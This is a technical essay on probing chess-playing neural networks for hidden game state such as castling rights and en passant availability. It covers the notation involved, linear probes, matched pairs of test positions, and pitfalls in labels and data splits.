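# Probing a learned model for the rules of chess: castling, en passant and other facts the board does not show

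## Chess rules the board does not show, and what it means to represent them

Chess has become a standard test case for research on what neural networks learn from examples. A network can learn to play just by training to predict how the written moves of past games continue, without seeing a board or being told the rules. Such networks make legal moves nearly all the time. There are two quite different explanations for this. Training may have built a mechanism inside the network that applies the rules, or the network may have learned which moves usually come next in positions that look a certain way, which is enough to make legal moves in most positions from games between humans.

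Most chess rules depend only on where the pieces are, so they are a poor test of whether a network represents more than the visible board. A bishop moves diagonally whatever happened ten moves ago. But whether a player may castle or capture a pawn en passant also depends on earlier moves. The facts that affect which moves are legal but can't be read from the placement of the pieces are the position's hidden state. A network that relies only on that placement should get some of these facts wrong.

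### Castling and en passant

Players name each square by its file (column a to h, from White's left) and its rank (row 1 to 8, from White's side). White's king starts on e1, with rooks on a1 and h1. Black's king and rooks start opposite, on e8, a8 and h8.

Castling moves the king and one rook in a single turn. The king goes two squares towards the rook, and the rook lands on the square that the king has just crossed. For White the board has to meet these conditions (Black's are the same on the eighth rank):

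| White castles | King | Rook | Must be empty | Black must not attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingside | e1 to g1 | h1 to f1 | f1, g1 | e1, f1, g1 |
| Queenside | e1 to c1 | a1 to d1 | b1, c1, d1 | e1, d1, c1 |

Queenside castling needs three empty squares because the rook has further to go, but the king never touches b1, so a Black rook attacking that square does not prevent castling. An attack on the castling rook does not prevent it either, as an editor's note in *The F.I.D.E. Laws of Chess*, an older text of the rules, states.

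Whether a player may castle also depends on earlier moves. The international federation's current Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2022) distinguish permanent obstacles to castling from temporary ones. A player permanently loses the right to castle once the king has moved, and loses the right to castle with a particular rook once that rook has moved. Attacked squares and pieces in the way prevent castling only temporarily.

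Castling involves two facts that are easy to confuse. The *castling right* means that neither the king nor the rook concerned has moved and that the opponent has not captured the rook. *Castling legality* means that the player can castle now, which requires both the right and everything in the table. In the sample game in FIDE's Laws, White castles queenside on move 10. White had held the right since the game began but could not use it until then, because the queen left d1 only on move 5, the bishop left c1 on move 7 and the knight left b1 on move 9.

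En passant is a type of pawn capture. A pawn on its starting square may advance two squares instead of one. If it lands directly beside an enemy pawn, that pawn may capture it as though it had advanced one square, but only on the very next move. The sample game also contains an en passant capture. White has a pawn on e5, Black plays a pawn from d7 to d5, and White's pawn takes it by moving diagonally to the empty square d6. If Black's pawn had reached d5 in two single steps, the board could look the same, but the capture would be illegal. *En passant availability* means the chance to make an en passant capture on the next move.

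Like any move, an en passant capture is illegal if it leaves the player's own king under attack. This can happen in an unusual way because the capture removes two pawns from the same rank at once. For example, if White's king is on a5, the two pawns are on d5 and e5, a Black rook is on h5 and the rest of the rank is empty, the capture would open the line between rook and king. It is therefore illegal, even though Black's pawn has just made its double step.

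### Notations for positions and moves

Forsyth-Edwards Notation, or FEN, describes a position in one line of text. Here is the sample game at the moment when White can capture en passant:

`rnbqkb1r/ppp2ppp/8/3pP3/3Qn3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNB1KB1R w KQkq d6 0 6`

The *PGN Standard*, which defines the format, divides the line into six fields. The first lists the pieces rank by rank, from the eighth to the first, with capital letters for White, lowercase letters for Black and digits for runs of empty squares. The other five give the side to move (`w`), the castling rights (`KQkq`, kingside and queenside for each player), the en passant square (`d6`), the number of plies (moves by one player) since the last capture or pawn move (`0`), and the number of the full move (`6`).

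Two of these fields are easy to misread. The castling field records rights, not whether castling is currently legal, so all four letters appear above even though pieces block all four castling moves. Under the *PGN Standard*, the en passant field names a square after every double pawn advance, whether or not an enemy pawn is in position to capture. After the opening moves 1. e4 c5, for example, the field reads `c6`, although no White pawn can capture there. In contrast, Walker and Lyons (2026) describe the en passant entry in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, a benchmark that trains networks to output the full state of the game after every move, as whether a capture is currently legal. Anyone who takes training labels from FEN lines has to check which of the two facts the software recorded.

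A short detour by two rooks shows the hidden state changing while the board does not. After 1. Nf3 Nf6 the castling field is `KQkq`. Now let both players take a rook out and back: 2. Rg1 Rg8 3. Rh1 Rh8. Every piece stands where it stood two full moves earlier, and the field has shrunk to `Qq`. Neither player can castle kingside again. (An experimenter would prefer a matched pair, two sequences of equal length that reach the same placement and differ in one piece of hidden state.)

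A single FEN line does not hold the list of earlier positions needed to apply the repetition rules. A player may claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, and the fifth occurrence ends the game. Under FIDE's definition, two positions are the same only if the same player has the move, the same pieces stand on the same squares, and all the possible moves are the same. The rook detour therefore does not count as a repetition, because moving the rook ended the right to castle with it.

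Two notations for moves are common. Portable Game Notation (PGN) usually gives the piece and its destination, as in `Nf3`, but writes kingside castling as `O-O`. UCI notation gives the start and end squares, so the same moves become `g1f3` and `e1g1`. The protocol text, *UCI (=universal chess interface)*, lists `e1g1` as White's short castling.

The choice of notation changes how hard the hidden state is to track. In UCI, White keeps the kingside castling right exactly as long as neither e1 nor h1 has appeared in the list of moves, because the king's first move must start on e1, the rook's first move must start on h1, and a capture of the unmoved rook must end on h1. A network could track this without representing the board. In PGN, the rook's move may be written `Rg1`, with no start square, so the network has to work out which rook moved. En passant is hard to track in both notations because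 `d7d5` in UCI could be a queen moving two squares, and `d5` in PGN could be a pawn moving from d6.

### Activations and linear probes

As a network processes the text of a game, each layer computes a list of numbers called its activation. A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on these activations without changing the network. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers, and its output answers a question such as whether White still has the right to castle kingside. If the probe does well on games it was not trained on, the activations contain the answer in a form simple enough for a weighted sum to extract.

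The best-known chess example is Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). He trained two networks on 16 million human games in PGN, one character at a time, and the larger made legal moves 99.8% of the time. His probes assigned each of the 64 squares to one of 13 classes (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour). The best probe classified about 99.6% of squares correctly, but it had no output for castling rights or en passant, so this figure measures only piece placement. Even a perfect probe of this design would give the same 64 outputs before and after the rook detour.

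Karvonen argues that a result like this shows real computation inside the network, because the state of the board is not a linear function of the moves and a linear probe has too little capacity to work it out by itself. That seems right for pieces, but the argument does not automatically extend to castling rights, at least in UCI, where it is enough to count how often e1 and h1 have occurred. A linear probe can compute a weighted sum of those counts.

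### Three claims in one phrase

Suppose a probe for castling rights works well. It is tempting to announce that the model represents the castling rule, and that could mean any of the following:

1. A probe can decode the hidden state from the model's activations.
2. The model updates that state correctly in any legal game.
3. The model uses that state when it chooses moves.

Claim 1 uses a weak sense of "represent", in which an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, whether or not the information affects behaviour. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. *Use and usability* (2026), a comparison of what different sciences mean by representation, puts this sense on its lowest level.

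A probe can score well on castling rights in human games even if the network's activations encode only where the pieces stand. In those games, White usually still has the kingside right when the king is on e1 and a rook is on h1. But if the rook has left h1 and returned, White has lost the right, and a probe relying on piece locations will still predict that White has it. A position like this, where the visible board suggests the wrong answer, is a hard case, and a test set drawn from ordinary games will contain few of them.

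Claim 2 covers "any legal game", and the experiments of Walker and Lyons show that a network can track human games almost perfectly yet make many more errors in random legal ones. They trained networks of several designs on 10 million human games to output all 75 labels of the state after every move: the 64 squares, plus castling rights, en passant, side to move and the counters. At the largest size, every design gave the complete state correctly after at least 99.95% of moves in new human games. They then tested the networks on random games, in which each move is chosen uniformly from the legal ones. When the random games were cut to the lengths of human games, the scores fell to between 96.6% and 99.0%. At full length, which averaged about 328 plies against 69 for human games, they fell to between 61% and 81%. The best network tracked 99.76% of human games without a single error, but only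 10.83% of the full-length random ones. Every move in the random games also occurs in the training data.

These networks were trained to predict the true state, a target that a network trained only to predict moves never gets, so their scores provide little direct evidence about move predictors. They do show that a network can track human games almost perfectly and still make frequent errors elsewhere. The score pools all 75 labels, so we cannot tell from it how many of the errors concerned castling.

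Claim 2 can in turn hold without claim 3. A network's activations might register the loss of the right to castle as soon as the rook leaves h1, in every game tested, while its later layers choose castling by a cruder test, such as whether the king and rook are at home with nothing between them. After the rook detour, with the bishop gone from f1 and the knight still on f3, the probe's output is correctly "no right", but the network castles anyway. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

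To test claim 3, researchers need an intervention, in which they change the network's activations and check the moves it then makes. The evidence so far concerns pieces, and it conflicts. Karvonen erased a piece from his larger network's activations without changing the text of the game, and 92% of the network's moves were then legal on a board without that piece, against 40.5% with no intervention. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks and concluded that in most of them the board a probe extracts plays no causal role in the next move. They probed only the last layer, while Karvonen's board probes did best in the middle to late layers, which may explain part of the disagreement.

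The later claims also do not always imply the earlier ones. A network could consistently use its record of the castling right even if that record is wrong after a rook detour, in which case claim 3 holds and claim 2 does not. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves the word "representation" for activations that carry information about a property, that the model uses for its task, and that can also misrepresent the property. In chess, such a misrepresentation should affect play. If the activations wrongly indicate that White still has a castling right, and the model uses them, it should be liable to castle illegally.

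Not everyone agrees that the definition should include the possibility of error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar set of criteria, proposed by Harding in 2023, and argues for dropping misrepresentation from the list. It also objects to tying representation to a particular task, as Harding's criteria do, because this makes the resulting claims less general. In chess experiments, though, it seems hard to avoid mentioning the task, because a network that has learned to predict human moves has little need to track castling rights in positions where no human would castle.

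### A rule is more than a state variable

Whether White has the right to castle kingside is a state variable, which is either true or false in a given position. The castling rule covers every position that legal moves can reach with White to play. In any such position, kingside castling is legal if and only if White has the right, f1 and g1 are empty, and Black attacks none of e1, f1 and g1.

Balogh and Jelasity write W(s) for the set of legal continuations of a move sequence s, and m(s) for the move the model picks. They call the model *sound* if m(s) belongs to W(s) for every legal sequence s after which a legal move exists. A single illegal move after any such sequence makes the model unsound, so no sample of well-played games can establish soundness.

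None of the 24 networks was sound. In one test, an opponent played White against each network, always choosing the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. One network, trained by ordinary next-token prediction on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 97.2% of these games. When White instead played the legal move the network rated most likely, the figure was 17.2%. Both figures cover illegal moves of all kinds, not castling in particular.

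Soundness tests only whether a network avoids illegal castling, so a network that never castled would pass. The rule also permits castling in some positions, and we can't require a network to learn this part perfectly. Balogh and Jelasity cite a classic 1967 result by Gold that no learner can be certain to recover from samples a model that generates all the valid sequences and only those. A fair test of the castling rule therefore has to include positions where castling is legal and check whether the network gives it a reasonable probability.

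A probe reports only the value of a variable in one position at a time, and its accuracy is an average over the positions the researcher collected. Most published chess probes decode only the contents of the 64 squares, so they do not test the additional variables that castling and en passant depend on. Adding a probe for the castling right would fill that gap for castling but would not test the rule. White's kingside castling can be treated as three yes-or-no conditions: White still has the right, the squares between king and rook are empty, and the king does not start on, cross or land on an attacked square. These conditions combine in eight ways, and castling is legal only when all three hold. A probe for the right separates the four combinations in which White has it from the four in which White does not, so it could be perfectly accurate even if the network castled through check.

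## Choosing a model and test positions that do not give the answer away

Some chess networks receive the castling rights as part of their input. A probe on such a network can score perfectly by recovering that input, so its score doesn't show whether the network can work out the rights itself. The first step is therefore to check what the model receives at each move. Test positions can also reveal the answer, because in ordinary games the placement of the pieces usually suggests the correct castling rights.

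### What each kind of model receives

Models that read move text receive only the moves played so far. Karvonen's networks read PGN, while those in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) read UCI. Neither notation has a symbol for castling rights or en passant availability. If such a model's activations contain these facts, the model has derived them from the moves.

Other models read positions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict how the chess engine Stockfish 16 would rate each legal move. Their largest network reached grandmaster level in blitz games against humans without searching ahead. Its input is a FEN string split into 77 tokens, which include the castling rights and the en passant square but no earlier moves.

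Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, receives a stack of recent boards and a few flags. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes its classical input as 112 planes, each an 8-by-8 grid of numbers, so each square has 112 numbers. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) itemises them. The pieces take up 96, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on the current board and on each of the seven before it. Eight flags mark whether each of those boards was a repetition, four cover castling and one gives the side to move. The last three numbers are a count of plies since the last capture or pawn move and two constants, so no plane records en passant.

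Monroe and colleagues also introduce Maia-3, a network that predicts human players' moves. It receives the same eight boards and the players' ratings, but no castling flags.

| Model | Input | Castling rights | En passant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen | PGN moves | derived from the moves | derived from the moves |
| *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* | UCI moves | derived from the moves | last move shows a two-square advance |
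| Ruoss and colleagues | one FEN line | in the input | in the input |
| Leela Chess Zero | eight boards and flags | in the input | derived from the last two boards |
| Maia-3 | eight boards and ratings | derived from the boards, if they go back far enough | derived from the last two boards |

Ruoss and colleagues list Leela and AlphaZero among the models with PGN input, meaning that these engines have the game's history. This label is misleading for probing because Leela's network never receives the moves as text, and its history goes back only seven boards.

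### Copying is not tracking

In the version of Leela that Monroe and colleagues trained, the vector for every square includes all four castling flags. A linear probe for White's kingside castling right can put a weight of 1 on the flag for that right and 0 on everything else. It will be correct in every position, including those where the rook has moved and returned, before the network has computed anything. If a probe still works ten layers later, the network has kept a copy of the flag. The network did not have to apply the castling rule, because the software that prepared the input had already replayed the game and applied it. The same is true of the searchless transformer, whose castling tokens come from the FEN line.

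A network that receives castling rights as input can't be used to test whether training produced a mechanism for tracking them. Supplying them makes sense when the goal is to build a chess player. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, does so because positions with identical boards can have different legal moves.

A network that receives castling rights as input can still be useful for other questions. The input doesn't include whether castling is legal, so if the network represents legality, it has to combine the right with information about which squares are empty and unattacked. Researchers can also easily test whether the network uses the right. With a FEN model, they can delete the `K` from the castling field and leave the rest of the line unchanged, which gives two inputs that differ only in White's kingside castling right.

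It is worth checking the code to see whether the castling flags record the right to castle or whether castling is legal on the current move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the paper that introduced AlphaZero for chess, describes its castling inputs as "the legality of castling". Read literally, this would mean that the kingside flag is off at the start of a game, because a bishop and a knight stand in the way. The flags seem more likely to record rights, in which case the kingside flag is on.

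### En passant in a stack of boards

Leela is a better subject for en passant because the network has to infer it from earlier boards. A Black pawn now on d5 has just made a double step if it was on d7 one board ago, but not if it was on d6.

A weighted sum of the raw input can detect a pawn's double step from d7 to d5. It adds the entries for "pawn on d7 before" and "pawn on d5 now" and subtracts those for "pawn on d7 now" and "pawn on d5 before". The total is 2 only after the double step. A probe that reads all 64 squares together could therefore compute the answer even if the network had not. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines a Leela network that has a separate vector for each square. At the input, the d5 vector records that a pawn has arrived but not where it came from, and the d7 vector records that a pawn has left but not where it went,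 so a probe that reads only one of them could not detect the double step. If a probe can detect it from the d5 vector alone at a later layer, the network must have moved information between squares.

The network and the engine around it also have different information. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the engine's own board stores the en passant target by marking pawns on ranks 1 and 8. So when the full engine avoids an illegal en passant capture, the reason may be that record rather than the network.

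*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a study of what AlphaZero's network learned during training, states that a single board fully captures the state. This appears to be wrong for en passant. The paper describes the input as 14 planes for each board plus 7 more. The 14 planes cover the twelve kinds of piece and the repetition count. Going by the description in the original AlphaZero paper, the other 7 are the player's colour, the total move count, four castling planes and the number of moves without progress. None of these records en passant rights, so with one board of history the network could not distinguish a pawn that has just advanced two squares from one that has advanced one.

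Researchers can accidentally remove the earlier boards from the network's input by storing test positions as FEN lines. The format is convenient, but a FEN line contains only one board, so something has to fill the other seven places in the stack. AlphaZero's format fills them with zeros when the game has no earlier boards, while Monroe and colleagues repeat the earliest board they have. With either method, if a pawn has just advanced from d7 to d5, no earlier board shows it on d7, and the network can't tell from its input that the en passant capture is legal. A probe would then fail for a reason unrelated to what the network learned. In lczerolens, a software library that builds Leela's input from a game, the repetition flag may also be wrong if the full history is not available, according to a comment in the code. Researchers should therefore store test positions as complete games, with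 every move from the start.

Models that combine inputs need the same care. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) attaches a text encoder to a frozen Leela network so that a written prompt can steer its play. The prompt may include part of the move history, so information about a recent double step could come from the boards or the prompt.

### PGN or UCI

Move-text models are the natural choice for the rest of the tests because they receive neither fact directly. PGN is generally the harder notation, since UCI gives the start square of every move, but PGN still contains clues. If White's king and rook are on their home squares but White has lost the kingside right, at least one of these pieces has moved and come back. The text records the return as a rook move to h1 or a king move to e1, typically `Rh1` or `Ke1`. A network could therefore get every hard case right by combining the piece placement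 with whether White has ever made such a move. A simple classifier trained on the text alone would show how much this clue helps.

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* shows that UCI lets a researcher append a start square to the moves of a game and see which end square the model predicts. After `f1`, for instance, a model that has kept track of the bishop there should predict a square on one of its diagonals. After `e1`, it should give `g1` a reasonable probability only if White can castle. In PGN, the piece letter comes first, so the researcher cannot choose the start square this way.

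### Two conventions for en passant labels

A probe also needs correct labels. For en passant, software either follows the *PGN Standard* and records a square after every double step, or records one only when a capture is legal. python-chess, a Python library that replays games and generates legal moves, supports both conventions, according to its reference page, *Core*. By default, it includes the en passant square in a FEN line only if the capture is fully legal, but its `fen` setting follows the standard. The Rust library shakmaty also deliberately departs from the standard by omitting the square unless there is a legal capture.

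A convention called X-FEN falls in between. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Forsyth-Edwards Notation* page, it gives the en passant square only when an enemy pawn stands beside the pawn that has advanced. In python-chess, the `xfen` setting ignores whether the capture would expose the capturing player's own king. The three settings produce different results for the positions below.

| Position | `fen` | `xfen` | `legal` |
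|---|---|---|---|
| After 1. e4 c5 | c6 | none | none |
| Black has just played d7 to d5 beside a White pawn on e5, but capturing would expose White's king on a5 to a rook on h5 | d6 | d6 | none |
| The sample game after Black's d5 | d6 | d6 | d6 |

A single project can easily mix these conventions. In python-chess, a board's `ep_square` attribute holds the *potential* en passant square, while the FEN line from the same board includes the square only if the capture is legal. A researcher who takes training labels from the attribute and test labels from the FEN lines will train and test the probe on different questions.

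The choice strongly affects the base rate, the share of positions where the answer is yes. Under the standard convention, each of the 16 pawns can make at most one double step in a game, so 10,000 games contain at most 160,000 positions with an en passant square. The human test games of Walker and Lyons contain 689,713 plies, so at most about 23% of their positions can have one. Their full-length random games contain 3,280,303 plies, which lowers the limit to about 5%. The true rates will be lower, because many pawns advance one square at a time or never move.

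The rate for legal captures must be much lower, since most double steps do not land beside an enemy pawn. Suppose, for example, that 10% of positions follow a double step and 0.2% allow a legal en passant capture. A probe that has learned nothing and always answers "no" would then score 90% under the standard convention and 99.8% under the legal one.

Under the standard convention, the en passant label depends only on the last move, but under the legal convention it also depends on where the enemy pawns stand and whether the capture would leave the player's own king under attack. The castling right and the legality of castling differ in a similar way. Walker and Lyons label castling by the right but en passant by whether the capture is legal. This is a reasonable way to describe a position, but if a network scored lower on en passant than on castling, part of the gap could come from the extra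 conditions in the en passant label. Recording both kinds of label for both rules is safer.

Walker and Lyons also split en passant into two outputs, with nine options for the file (none, or a to h) and three for the rank (none, 3 or 6). The file carries more information because the rank, as the Chessprogramming wiki's *En passant* page points out, is redundant. If White is to move, the target square is always on the sixth rank, so a probe that detects whose turn it is and whether there is a target will get the rank right.

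Finally, the place where the researcher reads the activations limits which labels can occur. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reads the board from PGN models at each period, because the correct board is unclear partway through a move, such as after the "f" in `Nf3`. The period follows the move number, so it is always White's turn at that point. A dataset built this way includes White's chances to capture en passant but none of Black's.

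### Why overall accuracy hides hard cases

Castling rights have the opposite problem to en passant, because a guess based on the board is usually right. In an invented sample of 10,000 positions, 5,000 have White's king on e1 and a White rook on h1. In 100 of those, White has lost the kingside right because the king or the rook moved and came back. A probe that has learned only to guess that the right exists when both pieces are at home would be wrong in just those 100 positions.

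| Positions | Number | Correct guesses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| King or rook away from home | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100% |
| Both at home, right kept | 4,900 | 4,900 | 100% |
| Both at home, right lost (hard cases) | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |

The first row must be 100%, because a king or rook missing from its starting square has moved or been captured. So half of the sample tests only piece placement. The guess scores 99% overall but fails on every position where the king and rook are on their starting squares and the right to castle has been lost.

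Averaging the accuracy on "yes" and "no" positions, a common remedy for uneven labels, does not help here because the hard cases are still a small minority of the "no" positions. The guess is correct in all 4,900 positions where White has the right and in 5,000 of the 5,100 where White does not, so its average is about 99%.

Ranking probes by overall accuracy can even favour the wrong one. A second probe might get all 100 hard cases right but make random mistakes in 2% of the other 9,900 positions. It would be correct in 9,802 positions, or 98%, and so rank below the guess, even though only the probe has any information about the history of the game. Accuracy on the hard cases therefore needs to be reported separately.

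No published figure seems to exist for how often hard castling cases occur in human games. Two results from Monroe and colleagues hint that they are rare or seldom matter. In early experiments with their engine network, the additional inputs, including the castling flags, did not change performance. And when they increased Maia-3's history from 7 earlier boards to 31, which would reveal much older king and rook moves, its accuracy at predicting human moves stayed at 55.4%. This is weak evidence, though, because a network can ignore castling rights and still predict nearly every move in a game correctly.

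A researcher could easily replay a month of Lichess games with python-chess and count the positions where White's king is on e1 and a White rook is on h1, but the library's `has_kingside_castling_rights` function returns false for White. The cases where the king returned, where the original rook returned, and where the other rook came to h1 are worth counting separately, because their histories could be quite different. For example, White loses both castling rights when the king moves, but only the kingside right when the h1 rook moves.

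Researchers running a targeted test don't have to rely on human games for these positions, since random legal play may produce more of them. Walker and Lyons say that targeted tests of castling and en passant could reveal further weaknesses.

En passant needs a different kind of hard case. In the Advance Variation of the French Defence (1. e4 e6 2. d4 d5 3. e5), White can never capture the d5 pawn en passant, because it advanced before White's pawn reached e5. The board doesn't show this, since the two pawns stand side by side with d6 and d7 empty, just as they would if the capture were available. The pawns may stay there for the next 20 moves, whereas the right to capture en passant lasts for only one. So when two pawns stand like this, the best guess from the board is usually "no", and the hard cases are likely to be the positions where the capture *is* available. A test set should contain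 plenty of both kinds of position.

### A matched pair for castling

Even in a test set of hard cases, a probe can use the number of pieces instead of the history if the positions in which White has lost the right to castle tend to come later in the game or have fewer pieces. Matched pairs of positions remove this problem because the two positions have the same piece placement and game length and differ only in the hidden state.

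Both games in the castling pair begin 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bc4 Bc5. They continue differently:

- Rook game: 4. Rg1 Nb8 5. Rh1 Nc6
- Knight game: 4. Ng1 Nb8 5. Nf3 Nc6

Every move is legal. In the rook game, the rook can go to g1 because the knight has left it. In the knight game, White's knight goes back to g1 and out again. Black's knight makes the same trip in both. After ten plies the pieces stand exactly where they stood after move 3, and it is White's turn. The FEN lines are:

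`r1bqk1nr/pppp1ppp/2n5/2b1p3/2B1P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R w Qkq - 8 6` (rook game)

`r1bqk1nr/pppp1ppp/2n5/2b1p3/2B1P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R w KQkq - 8 6` (knight game)

The only difference is the `K`. Both move counters match because neither game has had a capture or pawn move since Black's first move. The squares f1 and g1 are empty, and Black attacks none of e1, f1 and g1, because White's own pawn on f2 blocks the bishop on c5. White can therefore castle immediately in the knight game but not in the rook game, so the pair tests whether castling is legal as well as whether White still has the right to castle. The two games also have the same number of characters in PGN, which matters for a network that reads one character at a time.

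A probe that relies only on where the pieces stand must give the same answer for both games in a pair. It will be right about one and wrong about the other, so its accuracy over any set of such pairs is exactly 50%, whatever the base rate in ordinary games. A stricter score counts a pair as correct only if the probe gets both games right. Under this score, a probe that relies only on placement gets 0%, and one that guesses at random gets about 25%.

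Repetition still confounds the castling pair. The final position of the knight game already occurred after move 3, with the same player to move and the same rights, but the final position of the rook game is new because White had all its castling rights when the pieces last stood there. A probe might therefore detect repetition in the activations instead of the castling right. Leela even receives repetition as an input flag. The same problem would affect any pair in which a rook goes out and back in one game and a different piece does so in the other.

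One way to avoid this is to have White lose time in both games while Black keeps developing. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6:

- Rook game: 3. Rg1 Nf6 4. Rh1 d6 5. Bc4 Be7
- Bishop game: 3. Be2 Nf6 4. Bd3 d6 5. Bc4 Be7

White's bishop reaches c4 in one move in the first game and in three moves in the second. In the first game, White uses the two spare moves to move the rook out and back. As in the original pair, the final placement is the same in both games, and White has the kingside castling right in only one, where it can castle immediately. No position occurs twice in either game, so a probe that succeeds on the original pair but fails on this one was probably using repetition.

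Another remaining difference is that a rook has moved in one game and not in the other, so a probe might respond to any rook move. Adding games in which the queen's rook moves and returns helps address this. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Nc3 Nf6, White can play 4. Rg1 d6 5. Rh1 Be7, which loses the kingside right, or 4. Rb1 d6 5. Ra1 Be7, which loses the queenside right. Both lines reach the same placement. They are not a strictly matched pair, because two facts differ, but a probe for the kingside right has to distinguish which rook moved.

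The first castling pair also shows a limit of Maia-3's input. Maia-3 receives the current board and the seven before it. The rook is away from h1 only on the boards after plies 7 and 8, so from ply 16 onward the input includes neither of them. If both games continue with the same moves, neither player castles, and the players' ratings are the same, the rook game and the knight game then give Maia-3 the same input, although White can castle in only one of them. No amount of training could enable it to distinguish them. A move-text model still has `Rg1` and `Rh1` in its input.

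### A matched pair for en passant

The en passant pair needs only six plies:

- Double-step game: 1. e4 h6 2. Nf3 h5 3. e5 d5
- Single-step game: 1. e4 h5 2. Nf3 d6 3. e5 d5

In both games, Black spends three moves to get one pawn to h5 and another to d5. In the double-step game, the h-pawn takes two moves and the d-pawn one. In the single-step game, it is the other way round. The FEN lines, following either convention, are:

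`rnbqkbnr/ppp1ppp1/8/3pP2p/8/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq d6 0 4` (double-step game)

`rnbqkbnr/ppp1ppp1/8/3pP2p/8/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 0 4` (single-step game)

White can capture en passant on d6 only in the double-step game. The capture does not expose White's king, since Black's pawn on e7 still blocks the e-file. The castling rights and both counters are the same in both games. Neither game repeats a position, because Black has made only pawn moves, which can't be undone.

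The notation matters a lot for this pair. In UCI, the last move is `d7d5` in the double-step game and `d6d5` in the single-step game, so a probe that reads the activations just after that move could separate the two games from the text of that move alone. In the encoding of Walker and Lyons, where each move is a single token, the two moves are different tokens. In PGN, the last move is `d5` in both games, so the model has to use the earlier text to determine whether the pawn was on d7 or d6. Black's earlier `d6` is still a clue, but it is two plies back, and the model has to connect it with the pawn that moves now.

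A researcher can still run a useful en passant test on a UCI model by also including positions where the last move is `d7d5` but the piece that moved is a queen or a rook. The move text is the same as for a pawn, so the model has to track which piece stood on d7.

For a model that takes FEN as input, each of these pairs only tests whether it can read one character. Leela also receives the answer directly in the castling pair, as a castling flag. In the en passant pair, however, its current board and flags are identical, so it must infer the difference from the earlier boards. Whether a pair tests copying or inference therefore depends on the model's input.

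### Splitting the data by game

If a probe's training and test positions come from the same games, the test is too easy. The positions after plies 30 and 31 of a game differ by a single move, so a random split of positions would put near-copies of the training positions into the test set.

Castling rights make this worse because a player who has lost a right never gets it back. Suppose White's rook returns to h1 on move 12 and neither it nor the king moves until move 32. That game supplies about 40 hard cases in a row, all with the same label and much the same structure. A probe trained on half of them can recognise the other half without using any information about the rook's earlier moves. The 100 hard cases in the invented sample could therefore come from three games. Anyone reporting accuracy on hard cases should say how many games the cases came from.

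Walker and Lyons keep all positions from a game in the same set. They assign about 0.5% of the games to validation by applying a hash function to each game's identifier. The function always gives the same result for the same identifier, so anyone with the original identifiers can reproduce the split. Their training games come from March 2025 and their human test games from April 2025. When they estimate the uncertainty of their scores, they resample complete games rather than positions, because errors within a game are not independent.

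Training and test sets drawn from separate games still share openings. Ruoss and colleagues took their training and test games from different months, and 14.7% of the test boards also appeared in the training set, most of them from very early in the game. They kept these boards so as not to distort the distribution of positions. Such overlap can raise a probe's score on easy positions, but it should not help with a hard case like the rook game. The placement after 3. Bc4 Bc5 is common in human games, and White normally still has both castling rights there. A probe that has memorised this placement would wrongly predict that White can still castle kingside in the rook game.

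Balogh and Jelasity trained their probes on 50,000 games from the same set they had used to train the chess model. Such games are convenient for training a probe, but the test games should be new to both the probe and the model. Otherwise a good score might partly reflect games that the model has memorised.

Both games of a matched pair should go into the same part of the split, so that the probe is never tested on a placement it was trained on with the opposite label. A researcher who removes duplicate positions should compare the hidden game state as well as the pieces, because software that compares only the placement will treat the rook game and the knight game as duplicates and delete one of them.

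## Training a probe for the board, castling rights and en passant

Researchers first built board probes for Othello, where the discs on the board and the side to move determine which moves are legal. The design, later reused for chess, therefore has outputs only for the squares. Adding outputs for castling rights and en passant takes a few lines of code. The harder parts are deciding where to read the activations and how to score a probe for a condition that is almost always false.

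### From Othello to chess

In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in games made of random legal moves. They then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or nothing. Karvonen recounts that linear probes failed and only nonlinear probes, which are themselves small neural networks, succeeded.

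Nanda and colleagues got linear probes to work by changing the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. If the network stores whether a disc is "mine" or "yours", a probe that predicts whether it is black has to combine that fact with whose turn it is. No weighted sum of those two facts can do this, but a small neural network can. According to Karvonen, in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, the blog post that preceded his paper, Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probes had learned to do this.

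The probes performed poorly on a second Othello network, trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that its 132,921 training games were too few. He could test this with chess because billions of human games are available online, and he used about 120 times as many games.

### The procedure

The steps are the same for a square, a castling right or an en passant file:

1. Load the trained network and stop its weights from changing. From here on, training adjusts only the probe.
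2. Replay each game in a chess library and record the labels after every ply: the contents of the 64 squares, the four castling rights and the en passant square.
3. Run the text of the game through the network and store every layer's activation at the point where each move ends. One pass per game is enough, because a network of this type computes each activation only from the text up to that point.
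4. Fit a separate classifier for each fact at each layer.
5. Choose the layer and other settings on a second set of games, and report the scores on a third.

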